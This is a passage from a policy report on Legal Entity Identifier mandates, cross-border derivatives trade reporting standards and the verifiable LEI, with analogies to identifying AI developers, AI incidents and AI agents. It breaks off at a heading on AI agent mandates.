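| Borrowers in the euro area's loan register, by value of loans | 48% |
| Borrowers in the euro area's loan register, by number | 7% |
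| All eligible entities in Canada, the EU and the United States, by number | 2% to 7% |
| All eligible entities in Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia and Türkiye, by number | Below 0.1% |

The two rows on the loan register come from preliminary data for nine countries, but they help explain the rest of the table. Only 7 percent of borrowers had an LEI, yet those borrowers owed almost half the money. The high figures near the top of the table are shares of value, which depend mostly on large organisations, while the low figures at the bottom count every company equally, whatever its size. A mandate that applied only to the largest AI developers could similarly cover most use of advanced models while leaving out most developers.

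Companies that must report a trade are also easier to bring into the LEI system than the companies they trade with. In Mexico, nearly all reporting firms had an LEI, but the other party had one in less than half of new derivatives trades by value.

The number of LEIs rose sharply around January 2014, November 2017 and January 2018, when EU reporting rules took effect or changed. The FSB concluded from this pattern and the differences between countries that legal requirements, rather than voluntary programmes, had driven adoption.

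### Why companies rarely volunteer

ISDA and GFMA, two groups of financial firms, wrote to the FSB to ask for more mandates. In *FSB Thematic Peer Review on Implementation of the LEI* (2018), they explained that clients who trade infrequently see little reason to get an LEI, find registration troublesome, and do not want to pay the fees. Persuading these clients to renew is even harder, and sometimes impossible.

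The same letter contains an estimate of what the code is worth to a bank. Without an LEI, staff may spend 10 to 20 minutes matching a company's name in one database to its name in another. If a match takes 15 minutes and staff cost $60 an hour, each LEI saves a bank $15 a year. A company that deals with five banks would save them $75 by getting an LEI for $50, but the company would pay the fee and the banks would keep the savings. Many companies, especially small ones with local customers, made this complaint to the FSB.

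The second difficulty is what economists call a network effect, meaning that the code becomes more useful as more companies have it. Suppose Norland Bank has 50,000 business customers and would have to spend $300,000 a year on a system that uses LEIs. If only 7 percent of its customers have an LEI, the system would save $52,500 a year, so the bank does not build it. Customers then gain nothing from having an LEI, and few get one. The system would pay for itself once 40 percent of customers, or 20,000, had an LEI. Above that level, the bank could offer faster service to customers with LEIs, which would give the others a reason to get one.

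A mandate can push LEI coverage past the point where voluntary adoption takes over. In 2019 the FSB judged that coverage was still below that point, even after several years of mandates in derivatives and securities markets.

Estimates of the total benefit are large but uncertain. McKinsey and GLEIF put the potential savings for investment banks at more than $150 million a year, before subtracting the cost of adopting the code, though GLEIF has an interest in a high estimate. Chan and Milne put the private benefits at over $1 billion a year. Most of the savings in these studies would go to financial firms, so while they are a reason to want more LEIs, they give a small company little reason to buy one. Chan and Milne compare the LEI with the bar code, which spread without a legal mandate because manufacturers cannot sell through global supply chains without it. Companies rarely lose sales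 for lacking an LEI unless the law requires one.

### The European Union: "no LEI, no trade"

The EU's best-known mandate also made a company's access to the market depend on having an LEI. Under the Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR), which applied from 3 January 2018, investment firms must report their trades to regulators. If a client is a legal entity, a firm may not provide it with a service that leads to such a report until the client has supplied its LEI. Trading venues must also identify the issuer of every security traded on them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*, these duties apply regardless of where the client or issuer is based or what its own country requires. *ESMA grants last-minute relief on LEI requirements under MiFID II* (Hamblin, 2017) quotes the industry slogan "No LEI, no trade".

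This design lets regulators influence companies outside their jurisdiction. The EU cannot order a company in Brazil to get an LEI, but it can forbid a broker in Paris from trading for that company without one. A government could similarly forbid local companies from reselling a foreign AI model unless its developer had registered.

On 20 December 2017, two weeks before the rule applied, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) announced six months of relief. ESMA had learned in the preceding weeks that some investment firms would not obtain LEIs from all their clients in time, and that trading venues might have the same trouble with issuers from outside the EU.

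Suppose the Brazilian company places its order on 15 January and receives its LEI on 22 January. According to ICMA, a trade association for the bond market, regulators had planned a check that would have rejected the broker's report because the LEI was issued after the trade. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA issues statement on LEI implementation under MiFIR* (2017) explains that the relief allowed the broker to go ahead if it had first collected the documents it needed to apply for an LEI on the client's behalf. National regulators had to change their check to accept the later date.

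The relief therefore gave clients more time to get the code, but they still had to start the application. Venues could also report their own LEI when a non-EU issuer had none, so for a time some records named the venue in the field meant for the issuer.

The relief ended on 2 July 2018. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018), ESMA saw no need to extend it because coverage had increased significantly for both clients and issuers. But the FSB reports that in October 2018, 147,000 non-EU securities traded in the EU still had an issuer without an LEI, compared with 217,000 whose issuer had one. A foreign issuer may never have asked for its securities to trade in Europe, in which case it has little reason to respond when a European exchange asks for an LEI.

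Some foreign issuers did respond. ESMA had named China among the three jurisdictions with the most government securities traded in the EU without an LEI, and China's finance ministry obtained one in August 2018, a month after the relief ended. The timing suggests that the end of the relief prompted this, though the ministry may have had other reasons.

In the EU, too, the duty to renew falls mainly on the companies that file the reports. ESMA found that fewer than 1 percent of the LEIs in derivatives reports had lapsed. Among the six EU countries in the FSB's review, the renewal rate for all LEI holders in January 2019 ranged from 52 percent in Britain, then an EU member, to 78 percent in Spain. These figures are not fully comparable, because a company that stops trading disappears from the reports but still counts in the renewal rate. Still, the comparison suggests that companies keep their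 records current when they need them regularly.

### The United States: an early mandate and a late standard

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most derivatives, introduced its mandate before the global LEI system was ready. From 2012 it required companies to use a provisional code, the CFTC Interim Compliant Identifier, which it later replaced with the LEI.

American bank regulators took a softer approach and asked for an LEI only from banks that already had one. The Federal Reserve had its own identifier, which covered more institutions, and two other regulators were concerned about the burden on small institutions, including nearly 5,000 community banks. Accordingly, only 330 of the 1,261 national banks and federal savings associations under one regulator (26 percent) had an LEI, whereas nearly all derivatives trades by value had one for both parties.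 Comparing the two within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing Europe with Asia, although companies that trade derivatives also tend to be larger than community banks.

In December 2022 the Financial Data Transparency Act required nine US federal agencies to agree on common data standards, including a code for legal entities. The agencies published the final standards on 25 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The LEI became the common standard for legal entities on 1 October 2026.

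The standards have not so far obliged any company to get an LEI, because they bind only the agencies. Seven of the nine agencies must now write their own rules, due to take effect within two years of the joint rule, or by about mid-2028. An agency can require the LEI, request it only from companies that have one, accept a lapsed code, or keep its own identifier if it finds the LEI impractical. The CFTC is not among the seven, but it already has its own LEI mandate.

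Opponents of a mandate were relieved. Emily Brock of the Government Finance Officers Association, which represents public finance officials, said her group was "pleasantly surprised" to find no mandates in the rule (O'Donnell 2026, *SEC establishes joint data standards as required under FDTA*). Data experts expected fewer errors in regulators' data but said implementation was still some way off (FedScoop, *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins*).

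A common standard can still help, because an agency that later decides to ask for a code won't have to choose which one to use, and two agencies are less likely to choose different ones. But the FSB's findings suggest that few additional American companies will get an LEI until an agency requires it.

### India: borrowers and payments

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, spread the LEI by telling banks to require one from any corporate borrower whose total borrowing exceeded a threshold. Banks report the code to a central database of large loans, where the Reserve Bank can add up what different banks have lent to the same borrower or group. The three authorities in the Norland example could not make this calculation.

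The Reserve Bank started with the largest borrowers and lowered the threshold in stages. The last stage, in April 2025, reached companies that owed 50 million rupees, or roughly $600,000. Since April 2021, the Reserve Bank has also required LEIs for both the payer and the recipient when one organisation pays another 500 million rupees or more through its main payment systems.

The number of active LEIs in India grew by 49.2 percent in 2025, compared with 13.5 percent worldwide, according to *The LEI in Numbers* (Kech, 2026). Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, attributes India's growth to the phased rule for borrowers. India had the second-largest number of active LEIs of any country, and net additions in 2025 made up about a third of them.

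India's renewal rate has been high throughout, but it fell as the rules reached smaller companies. It went from 93 percent in January 2019, the highest of the 24 countries and territories in the FSB's table, to 79.3 percent at the end of 2025. It was nearly the same in mid-2026, when some of the codes issued in 2025 had come up for their first renewal. Lending rules may be effective at keeping records current because a company must return to its bank whenever it wants to extend a loan.

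### Payments and technology suppliers

The LEI is now spreading to ordinary payments. Banks check the names in payment messages against sanctions lists, and they can delay an innocent company's payment because its name resembles that of a sanctioned company. If the message includes an LEI, the bank can tell the two companies apart.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has included the LEI in Recommendation 16, its standard on the information that must accompany a payment. Kech calls this a landmark. However, the LEI is one of several codes that the standard accepts for companies, so the change encourages adoption but does not require it.

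The Bank of England went further in May 2025, when it began requiring LEIs in payments between financial institutions through CHAPS, its system for large sterling payments. Most of these institutions probably had LEIs already, so the rule may have led to few new ones. It mainly makes existing LEIs more useful, because every bank in the system must now be able to process them.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, extends the LEI beyond finance. Banks and other financial firms must identify the companies that supply their information technology, so that regulators can see how many firms depend on the same supplier. A supplier registered in the EU can use either an LEI or a European company number, but one registered elsewhere must have an LEI. An American AI developer that sells its models directly to European banks would probably count as a supplier,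 so some of the developers in an AI register may already have LEIs.

Kech credits this law with strong LEI growth in 2025 in Latvia (35.1 percent) and Lithuania (26.1 percent). This is a little puzzling, since suppliers registered in those countries could have used the European number instead. Growth rates can also look high in countries that started with few LEIs.

The next two countries on Kech's list do not fit the pattern of mandates. The number of LEIs grew by 22.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 18.7 percent in Saudi Arabia. Kech attributes this to local issuers' efforts to find customers, so persuasion can evidently produce growth too, at least for a year.

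### How much did the mandates cause?

Governments first required LEIs in derivatives and securities markets, where companies are large, trade across borders and have the most to gain from a common code. Some of these companies would have got an LEI without a mandate. In Spain, 77 percent of large companies had one, compared with 56 percent of medium-sized ones, and in Italy the figures were 40 and 27 percent. A simple comparison of companies inside and outside a mandate will therefore overstate the law's effect, because some of the difference is due to size.

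Comparisons between countries are also flawed because one country's mandate can affect companies elsewhere. Argentina had no mandates of its own but told the FSB that its companies got LEIs when foreign rules required them, so some of the adoption there only looks voluntary.

The timing is better evidence. If companies had wanted LEIs for their own purposes, they would have had no reason to rush to get them around January 2018, and fewer would have lacked one two weeks before the deadline. India's rule could provide a stronger test. Borrowers just above the threshold are much like those just below it, so researchers could compare how many in each group got an LEI. The FSB's review makes no such comparison.

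The evidence that mandates increase renewal is weak. The FSB wrote that both adoption and maintenance were significantly lower where there were no mandates, but its table offers little support for the claim about maintenance. The average renewal rate was 68 percent in the 12 jurisdictions that made renewal compulsory for some uses and 64 percent in the other 12. These averages give small and large countries equal weight, but there were large exceptions. Japan had no mandate and a rate of 92 percent, while the United States had more than 20 rules and a rate of 46 percent.

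One possible explanation is that a mandate brings in many companies that need the code only once. A small American firm that hedges a single loan with a derivative must get an LEI, but may have no use for it a year later. In Japan, where fewer companies had to get one, those that did may have kept needing it. If so, a mandate can raise the number of current records while lowering the renewal rate.

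### Who should pay, and for which code

Small companies object most often to the cost of an LEI. Prices fell in the system's early years. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission assumed that an LEI would cost $220 at first and $120 a year afterwards, or $700 over five years. By 2019 a company in almost any country could pay $65 at first and $50 a year afterwards, or $265 over five years. Mandates probably contributed to the fall, because they increased the number of LEIs across which issuers could spread their fixed costs. Prices do not seem to have fallen much since. American agencies put the usual fee in 2026 at $50 to $100 a year, according to the Federal Register.

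The fee is only part of the cost. The CFTC estimated that supplying the information for an LEI record takes two hours. At $60 an hour, that is $120 of staff time, more than the fee. Companies that commented on the American standards also listed the cost of new systems and training, and of collecting LEIs from customers and suppliers over whom they have no authority.

The agencies replied that the joint standards impose no costs, because each agency will decide later what to require and can ask less of small companies. They also promised to analyse the costs then. Their reply is legally correct, but it only postpones the question of cost. Some commenters feared that once the LEI was the official standard, agencies would treat its cost as settled.

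Local governments also objected because the money to repay a municipal bond may come from a single project, such as a toll road, that is not a legal entity and so cannot have an LEI. An investor could not tell from the issuing city's LEI which project would repay the bond. Some also argued that federal law prevents the Securities and Exchange Commission from requiring them to file documents before they sell bonds. The agencies left these matters to the Commission's own rule.

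Many countries already give companies a cheap or free identification code. Thirteen jurisdictions told the FSB that such codes were an obstacle to the LEI. Switzerland, for example, gives every business a free number, and replacing it would mean changing laws and computer systems across the government.

But a national code works poorly for foreign borrowers. Italy's central bank could identify Italian borrowers by their tax codes, but it had only a name and a country for foreign borrowers, so it could count one as two, as in the Norland example. The LEI reduced these errors, and Italy kept its tax codes. No FSB member planned to replace all its codes with the LEI or to require an LEI from every eligible entity. In *Transparency by Design*, Edwards-Holmes (2025) argues for broader use of the LEI in the United States, which has no national company register. The proposed register would identify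 companies by their LEIs and name the people who own them.

The last objection concerns fees. The American law calls for a code under an "open license", and some commenters argued that a code with a yearly fee does not qualify. Others objected to requiring American companies to pay a foreign organisation. The agencies answered that the licence requirement applies to the public data, which are free, not to registration. They added that seven American authorities sit on the committee that oversees GLEIF.

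These answers address the legal complaint but not the mismatch between who pays and who benefits. To lower the cost, the FSB suggested letting banks do some of the issuers' work, as validation agents now can. GLEIF had 23 of these agents by the end of 2025, and Kech expects them to help with renewals. The agents could save a company time as well as money.

Lower fees alone may not be enough. In 2019 Chinese companies could get and renew an LEI for free, yet 43 percent of the Chinese codes due for renewal had lapsed.

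## Reporting derivatives trades across borders

An LEI identifies each party to a derivatives trade, but regulators also need to know whether two reports describe the same trade. Governments made firms report their trades before agreeing on a common code to identify each trade or on what the other fields meant. Regulators therefore received tens of millions of records that they could not reliably add up, and firms later had to rebuild their reports to meet common standards. In the EU, about a tenth of reports still had no matching report from the other party at the end of 2025, almost 12 years after reporting began.

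### Repositories before standards

At their Pittsburgh summit in September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives, which the parties negotiate privately instead of trading on an exchange. The reports go to a trade repository, a central database that records each contract and any later changes. The leaders wanted regulators to see dangerous exposures as they built up and to detect market abuse.

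A few repositories already existed, including one run by DTCC, whose records had eased fears about credit default swaps on Lehman. According to the FSB's *Thematic Review on OTC Derivatives Trade Reporting* (2015), the industry association ISDA tried to keep the number small by inviting bids to run a repository for each class of derivative. Competition and national rules worked against this. By September 2015, 20 repositories were operating in 17 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions, and in six jurisdictions government bodies or similar organisations collected the reports.

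The FSB had foreseen the difficulty in 2010, when it wrote that data from more than one source had to be in a form that regulators could combine worldwide. In January 2012 the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), which represents central banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents market regulators, published a list of suggested fields. They included a "unique transaction identifier" for interest rate swaps but left its description blank.

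Countries wrote their own rules in the meantime. Some did not specify a date format, or left it unclear whether a field was compulsory. Each repository could also choose its own data format, so a regulator that needed data from three repositories might have to build three connections. Most repositories ran only basic checks on the data firms sent, because they were waiting for regulators to tell them what to reject.

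Countries also disagreed about who should report. American rules, which took effect in stages from the end of 2012, generally require only one side of the trade, usually the dealer, to report. In the EU, both sides have had to report since February 2014, as Markets Media's *FSB Highlights Trade Reporting Problems* explains. A regulator can find errors by comparing the two reports, but only if it can tell which two belong together. Requiring one report is cheaper and avoids that problem, but leaves the regulator with nothing in the database to check the report against.

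### One swap, two reports

Suppose an EU bank and an American fund agree to a swap on $100 million. The fund pays the bank 4 percent a year, and the bank pays the fund a rate that moves with the market. The $100 million, called the notional amount, is never exchanged and is only used to calculate the payments. If the market rate is 3.5 percent, the fund owes the bank a net $500,000 for the year.

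The bank must report the swap to a repository in the EU. If the bank is also registered as a dealer in the United States, it must report the same swap to a repository there. Without common standards, the two reports might look like this.

| Field | Report in the EU | Report in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction code | EB-7781-2014 | 10302X00042 |
| Parties | LEIs of the bank and the fund | LEIs of the bank and the fund |
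| Notional amount | 100,000,000 | 100 million |
| Start date | 05/03/2014 | 03/05/2014 |
| Fixed rate | 4 | 0.04 |
| Product | Swap | Interest rate, fixed for floating |

Adding up the two databases gives $200 million of swaps. A program could treat reports with the same LEIs and amount as duplicates, but if the bank and the fund had agreed two $100 million swaps that day, it would count $100 million instead of $200 million. If every report of a swap carries a code unique to that swap, the program gets the right total whether there was one swap or two.

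Clearing adds more reports because a clearing house replaces a swap between two banks with two new contracts, one with each bank. If the original swap is for $100 million and both sides of each contract report it, the repositories hold six reports totaling $600 million. A regulator that can pair the reports can count each of the three contracts once, then remove the original, which has ended, leaving $200 million.

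The FSB's 2015 review suggests how much duplication there was. National authorities reported $1,882 trillion in outstanding derivatives, and the repositories reported $2,263 trillion. The BIS put the figure at $630 trillion, about a third of the authorities' total. The FSB deliberately left duplicates in to show the scale of the problem. Some of the gap may also come from differences in which trades each source covers.

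The BIS reached its figure by a much simpler method. It asks large dealers for their totals and halves the amount for trades between two of these dealers, since both report the same trade. This survey was more useful for measuring the market's size than some 60 million trade records. But it cannot show which firms would lose money if a particular dealer failed, which was the question regulators could not answer about Lehman.

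### A code for each trade

In November 2014, five years after the Pittsburgh summit, CPMI and IOSCO set up a group to standardise the data. The two bodies published their guidance on the Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) in February 2017.

A UTI works only if one organisation generates it and everyone else copies it, so most of the guidance is a sequence of tests for deciding which organisation that is. If a clearing house is a party to the contract, it generates the code. If the parties made the trade on an electronic platform, the platform usually does. Later tests cover other trades, including swaps that fall under two countries' rules. For those swaps, the rules of the country with the earlier reporting deadline generally determine who generates the code. If these tests don't settle the question, the parties may agree between themselves, and a fallback rule applies if they don't agree.

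A UTI has up to 52 characters and begins with the LEI of the organisation that generated it. Two organisations therefore cannot produce the same UTI by accident, and nobody has to run a central register of trades.

The weak point is the handover of the trade's identifying code from one party to the other. In the EU, firms must report a trade by the end of the next working day. If the bank generates the code but sends it late, the other party may have to report under its own code. A computer will then treat the two reports as separate trades, as it will if one party mistypes the code.

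An AI incident code could work similarly, with the first organisation to report an incident generating the code from its own LEI. Passing on the code would be harder than it is for a swap, where the two parties know each other. A developer and a hospital that uses its model may report the same failure without knowing that the other has done so.

### A code for each product, and common fields

The Unique Product Identifier (UPI) describes the kind of contract. Thousands of swaps that exchange a fixed dollar rate for the same floating rate share one UPI, though each has its own UTI. CPMI and IOSCO published guidance on the UPI in September 2017. In 2019 the FSB chose the Derivatives Service Bureau as the sole issuer. The bureau is a subsidiary of the association of agencies that issue securities codes. A firm enters the features of its contract, and the bureau returns the existing code for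 that combination or creates a new one.

Before the UPI existed, regulators had to infer the type of contract from other fields in the trade report. One authority told the FSB that it had to identify basis swaps this way, in which both sides pay a floating rate. If two authorities infer the type differently, they will get different totals for the same market, even after removing every duplicate.

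The third standard, the Critical Data Elements (CDE), covers most of the other fields. CPMI and IOSCO published it in April 2018. For each field, it sets a definition, a format and the permitted values. For example, every country that collects the fixed rate should record 4 percent as 0.04, so that a computer doesn't read it as 400 percent. The standard does not oblige countries to collect every field, so one country may ask for details that another does not.

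The next table shows when each standard was ready and when firms had to start using it. The American dates are those of the CFTC, the derivatives regulator.

| Standard | International guidance | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTI | February 2017 | December 2022 | April 2024 | National standard issued September 2024 |
| UPI | September 2017 | January 2024 | April 2024 | National standard issued September 2024 |
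| CDE | April 2018 | December 2022 | April 2024 | National standard issued September 2024 |

The EU and the United States had each asked for a transaction code from the start, but under their own rules. The EU's change came with a wider reform, EMIR REFIT, which Mondaq's *ESMA's Data Quality Report* dates to April 2024. China's central bank and securities regulator issued the three standards together and, according to the IMF, were still discussing in April 2025 how to implement them.

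Even the fastest of these adopters took more than four years to make the guidance mandatory. Each regulator had to consult on new rules, and firms and repositories then needed time to change their systems.

Since October 2020, the Regulatory Oversight Committee, which also oversees GLEIF, has governed all three standards. It decides on changes to them and oversees the Derivatives Service Bureau's work on the UPI. It cannot make countries adopt the standards or dictate when they do so, and jurisdictions can therefore still use different versions of a field until slower regulators catch up.

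### How many reports find their partner

The best measurements come from the EU, because both sides of a trade report there. A report is "unpaired" if the repositories cannot find the other side's report of the same trade. *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, by the reporting-software company Cappitech, gives ESMA's figures. Before the reform, an estimated 40 percent or more of trades were unpaired, with no matching UTI. The share fell to 33.9 percent in May 2024, just after the reform took effect, and to 20.5 percent that December.

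ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) continues the series. The next table shows the share of records with each problem.

| Problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No partner for the report | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of open trades | About 30% | 10–12% |
| The two parties report different numbers of new trades | About 50% | Below 20% |
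| Out-of-date valuation | 25% | Below 5% |
| Blank or abnormal end date | About 11% | About 2% |

Part of this improvement was a recovery from disruption caused by the reform. When the new rules took effect, the share of records with an error in at least one field rose to 20 percent, according to Cappitech. It later fell to between 1 and 2.5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent under the old rules. A comparison that starts in mid-2024 therefore overstates the benefit of the new standards. The fall in the unpaired share from over 40 percent before the reform to 10–12 percent is a fairer measure, although the first figure is an estimate and ESMA may not have calculated the two in the same way.

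Follow-up by regulators, as well as the standards, improved the data. In late 2024, ESMA asked regulators in 18 countries to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. Fines probably mattered less, because EU regulators imposed only two sanctions for breaking the derivatives reporting rules in 2024, with fines totalling €90,000. ESMA counted 184,000 reporting counterparties in 2025.

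The EU's repositories hold about 35 million reports on open trades, so even if only 10 percent are unpaired, roughly 3.5 million to 4 million have no corresponding report from the other party. Other fields have improved less steadily. The share of records with no valuation rose above 25 percent in the second quarter of 2025 before falling to around 10 percent. Without a valuation, a regulator cannot tell how much one party currently owes the other.

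Paired reports can also contradict each other. If one bank reports a swap at $100 million and the other at $10 million, a shared UTI will link the two reports, but someone must still find out which is right. In the EU's similar reporting system for securities loans, a high share of paired reports still give conflicting details about the loan or its collateral.

### Reports without names

Privacy and bank secrecy laws created a different gap. A bank that reports a trade under foreign rules may have to send its client's name abroad, and some countries forbid this or require the client's consent. ISDA told the CFTC that the problem might arise with clients from 20 jurisdictions, including China, France, India and Switzerland.

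Regulators in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States responded by letting firms leave out the name, a practice called masking. A masked swap still counts towards the size of the market, but a regulator adding up what one fund owes to all its dealers will miss it. The FSB's review found that some regulators had accepted firms' claims that foreign law prevented disclosure, without checking them.

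In many countries the client could solve the problem by consenting to the disclosure, though sometimes only for one trade at a time. The FSB's members agreed to allow a single standing consent for all trades and to remove the other barriers by June 2018. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) reports that all but three of the 25 member jurisdictions had done so. Mexico still had a prohibition that consent could not overcome, Saudi Arabia required official approval, and China's position was unclear. Masked trades typically made up 5 percent or less of the total, although in one repository they made up 11 percent of equity derivatives.

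This part of the programme went fairly well, perhaps because each government could fix its own law without waiting for the others, and because the FSB publicly named those that had not done so.

### Access for foreign regulators

Complete reports help a regulator only if it is allowed to read them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, other authorities that wanted direct access to an American repository had to sign a confidentiality agreement. They also had to promise to indemnify the repository and its regulator, which means covering their costs if sharing the data led to a legal claim. Public bodies often cannot promise to pay an unlimited sum, and several told the FSB that they would have great difficulty complying.

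Firms in Canada reported under Canadian rules, but to repositories in the United States. The Ontario Securities Commission could read the Canadian data because it had registered those repositories itself. The Bank of Canada had not registered them, so it would have had to accept the indemnity even to get direct access to records of its own country's trades. By late 2015, no foreign authority had access to the data that firms reported under American rules, and neither did other American authorities, which were subject to the same condition.

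Congress repealed the indemnity requirement in December 2015, in a law that was mainly about funding for roads. The confidentiality agreement remained.

The EU also restricted foreign authorities' access to its data. Authorities from a country without a trade repository could get direct access by signing a memorandum of understanding with ESMA, as Australia's did. Countries with repositories, which had the most data to offer in return, also needed an international agreement with the EU. Some American authorities said that US law would treat such an agreement as a treaty, which they might have no power to sign.

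Regulators could also ask a foreign counterpart to look up trade data for them. The FSB found in 2015 that many countries allowed this in principle, but it found no working example. Those countries said they had received no requests. By 2018, twelve jurisdictions had changed their rules on access or were doing so, and regulators had signed many agreements.

Agreements between pairs of authorities become harder to manage as more countries join. If 20 authorities each want data from all the others, they need 190 agreements, and each one may allow access to different fields for different purposes.

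### Why there is no global pool

A single pool would replace those agreements with one set of rules. In September 2014 the FSB published a study of how to build one (FSB 2014). At the time, 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or had announced that they would. One option was to copy all the data into a central database. Another was to leave the data where they were and build a central index for finding the relevant records when a regulator submitted a query. In the study, the FSB preferred either option to the existing arrangement, in which every authority had to combine the data itself.

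The study described common identifiers as critical for any of the options, but Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) notes that it advised against delaying work on the pool until they were ready. Before any formal project began, it recommended settling what changes in law a pool would need, who would govern it, and what it would cost. The legal work took until at least 2018 and the identifiers until 2022 or later in the largest markets, and no project followed.

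The pool's purpose was also in doubt. The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes the response of the FOA, a trade association for futures and options firms, which called it premature to study how to combine the data before the FSB had defined why. The FOA's members had an interest in delay because they would have had to supply the data, but the objection has some force. A regulator measuring the world market can use the BIS survey, and one worried about a particular bank can ask that bank's supervisor. A pool would be most useful for finding a risk that nobody has thought to ask about, as in the table of banks and insurers that became the International Data Hub. It is hard to show in advance that this benefit justifies the cost.

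The hub's task was also much easier because it covered only about 30 banks. A pool of trade data would contain tens of millions of records about firms of every size, and many of those firms' home regulators would have little influence over who read the records.

### Should the standards have come first?

The case for starting early is that regulators used the data despite its flaws. During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, some national authorities in the EU checked derivatives reports almost daily to monitor the market. In 2023 they also used the reports to look for firms exposed to troubled American regional banks. Both episodes came before the April 2024 reform. If the EU had waited for the UTI and the other standards, its regulators would have had no such reports in either crisis.

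Regulators also learned from the early reports which rules were too vague. Many first used the data to see whether firms were complying and where better standards were needed. The blank space in the 2012 list suggests that the experts did not yet know exactly what a transaction code would have to do.

But these successes were mostly within one legal system, where a single regulator could set the format and press firms to correct their mistakes. The early data were much less useful for the G20's larger aim of a cross-border view. In 2015 the FSB found that data from the newer repositories were then too poor for authorities to map the network of exposures between firms. ESMA's 2026 report says that the ECB still regards data quality as a significant obstacle to making full use of the trade reports.

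Firms had to pay for their reporting systems twice. When the EU changed its rules, firms had 180 days to convert about 12 million open positions to the new format, according to Cappitech. By February 2025 they had updated all but 2 percent of them. Firms may soon have to make further changes. In June 2025 ESMA asked for views on simplifying three overlapping sets of reporting rules, possibly by letting firms report each trade only once. It planned to publish its recommendations and a cost-benefit analysis in 2026.

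Nobody seems to have published a figure for the worldwide cost of the conversion or compared it with the cost of another decade without data, so the claim that retrofitting cost more than waiting would have is unproven. The claim also assumes that the standards would have taken just as long if regulators had started sooner. The group that wrote them needed a little over two years for the UTI and about three and a half for the CDE. If the G20 had set up the group in 2009, the guidance might have been ready before EU firms sent their first reports. A first version would probably have needed revision, because experts would have had less experience to draw on, but even a rough rule on who generates the transaction code could have prevented many of the unpaired reports.

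The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is the best evidence that derivatives reports could use common codes across borders. Firms could keep their interim codes, called pre-LEIs, when the global system started, because the issuers already shared a standard. Transaction codes had no shared standard, and for years the two sides of a swap could report it under different codes.

Governments starting to collect reports on AI incidents would avoid much of this trouble by agreeing on how to identify the developer, the model and the incident before the reports accumulate. They do not need to agree on every field first.

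## The verifiable LEI and its proposed use for AI agents

Common codes let a regulator match two reports of the same trade, but they do not prove who sent either one. LEIs are public, so a fraudster can look up a company's code and put it on an invoice. GLEIF therefore created the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a signed credential which proves that a person or system acts for the organisation behind an LEI. In 2026 it published a proposal to extend the vLEI to AI agents, programs that can do tasks such as placing orders without a person approving each step. A supplier could then check which company sent an agent and what the agent may buy. The design is unfinished, and the credential would not show which model runs the agent or whether the agent works as intended.

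### From GLEIF to a named person

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, one the signer keeps secret and one the signer publishes. The signer's computer uses the secret key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message.

XBRL International, a non-profit that maintains a standard for business reports, points out in *GLEIF makes the case for verifiable identity in digital documents* (2026) that such a signature alone reveals little about which company issued a document or whether the signer had the authority to issue it. The vLEI adds this information through a chain of credentials that starts with GLEIF. Suppose that Tarn Tools, an invented manufacturer, wants a credential for its finance director, Ms Ito.

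The first link connects GLEIF to a qualified vLEI issuer, a company that GLEIF has approved to issue these credentials. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure. At least two of the issuer's representatives join a live video call, on which GLEIF bans filters and avatars. GLEIF checks their identity documents and sends a message unique to that call, which each representative must sign with their secret key. This shows that the person on the call controls the key. The ban on avatars will not stop a fraudster with a convincing AI-generated face, so the procedure relies heavily on the document check. GLEIF then signs the issuer's credential. The issuer must requalify every year, and GLEIF revokes the credential if the issuer fails to do so or lets its own LEI lapse.

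The second link connects the issuer to Tarn. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), Tarn should appoint at least three representatives if it has enough suitable staff, and at least two must sign to accept the credential. The representatives go through the same kind of video call. One employee of the issuer creates and signs the credential, and a second approves and signs it. The issuer revokes the credential if Tarn's representatives send a signed request.

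Tarn's LEI must also be current, according to GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026). A company with a lapsed LEI would therefore have to renew it before getting a vLEI. If the vLEI becomes useful in daily business, companies will have a reason to renew their LEIs that the public code alone does not provide.

The third link connects Tarn to Ms Ito. The issuer signs her credential too, but GLEIF's *Authorization vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) allows this only on Tarn's instructions. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the issuer to confirm her name and role in an official source such as the company register. If the register does not list her, the issuer may accept notarised articles or board minutes, but not a page on Tarn's own website. Ms Ito must also let GLEIF publish her name and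 role. Tarn must have the credential revoked if she leaves, changes jobs or withdraws that consent.

Anyone who receives a document signed by Ms Ito can follow the signatures back to GLEIF. Revoking any credential in the chain invalidates all the credentials below it, with one exception. If an issuer loses its credential, its customers have 90 days to move to another issuer before their own credentials stop working.

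GLEIF states explicitly that a valid credential does not mean that Tarn is honest or obeys the law. GLEIF also makes Tarn liable if Tarn's representatives misuse the credential.

The existing chain could already be useful for AI reporting. Anyone can send a regulator a false incident report that quotes a developer's LEI. If developers signed their reports with a vLEI, the regulator could tell which reports really came from them. GLEIF lists regulatory filing among the vLEI's intended uses.

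### A mandate for an AI agent

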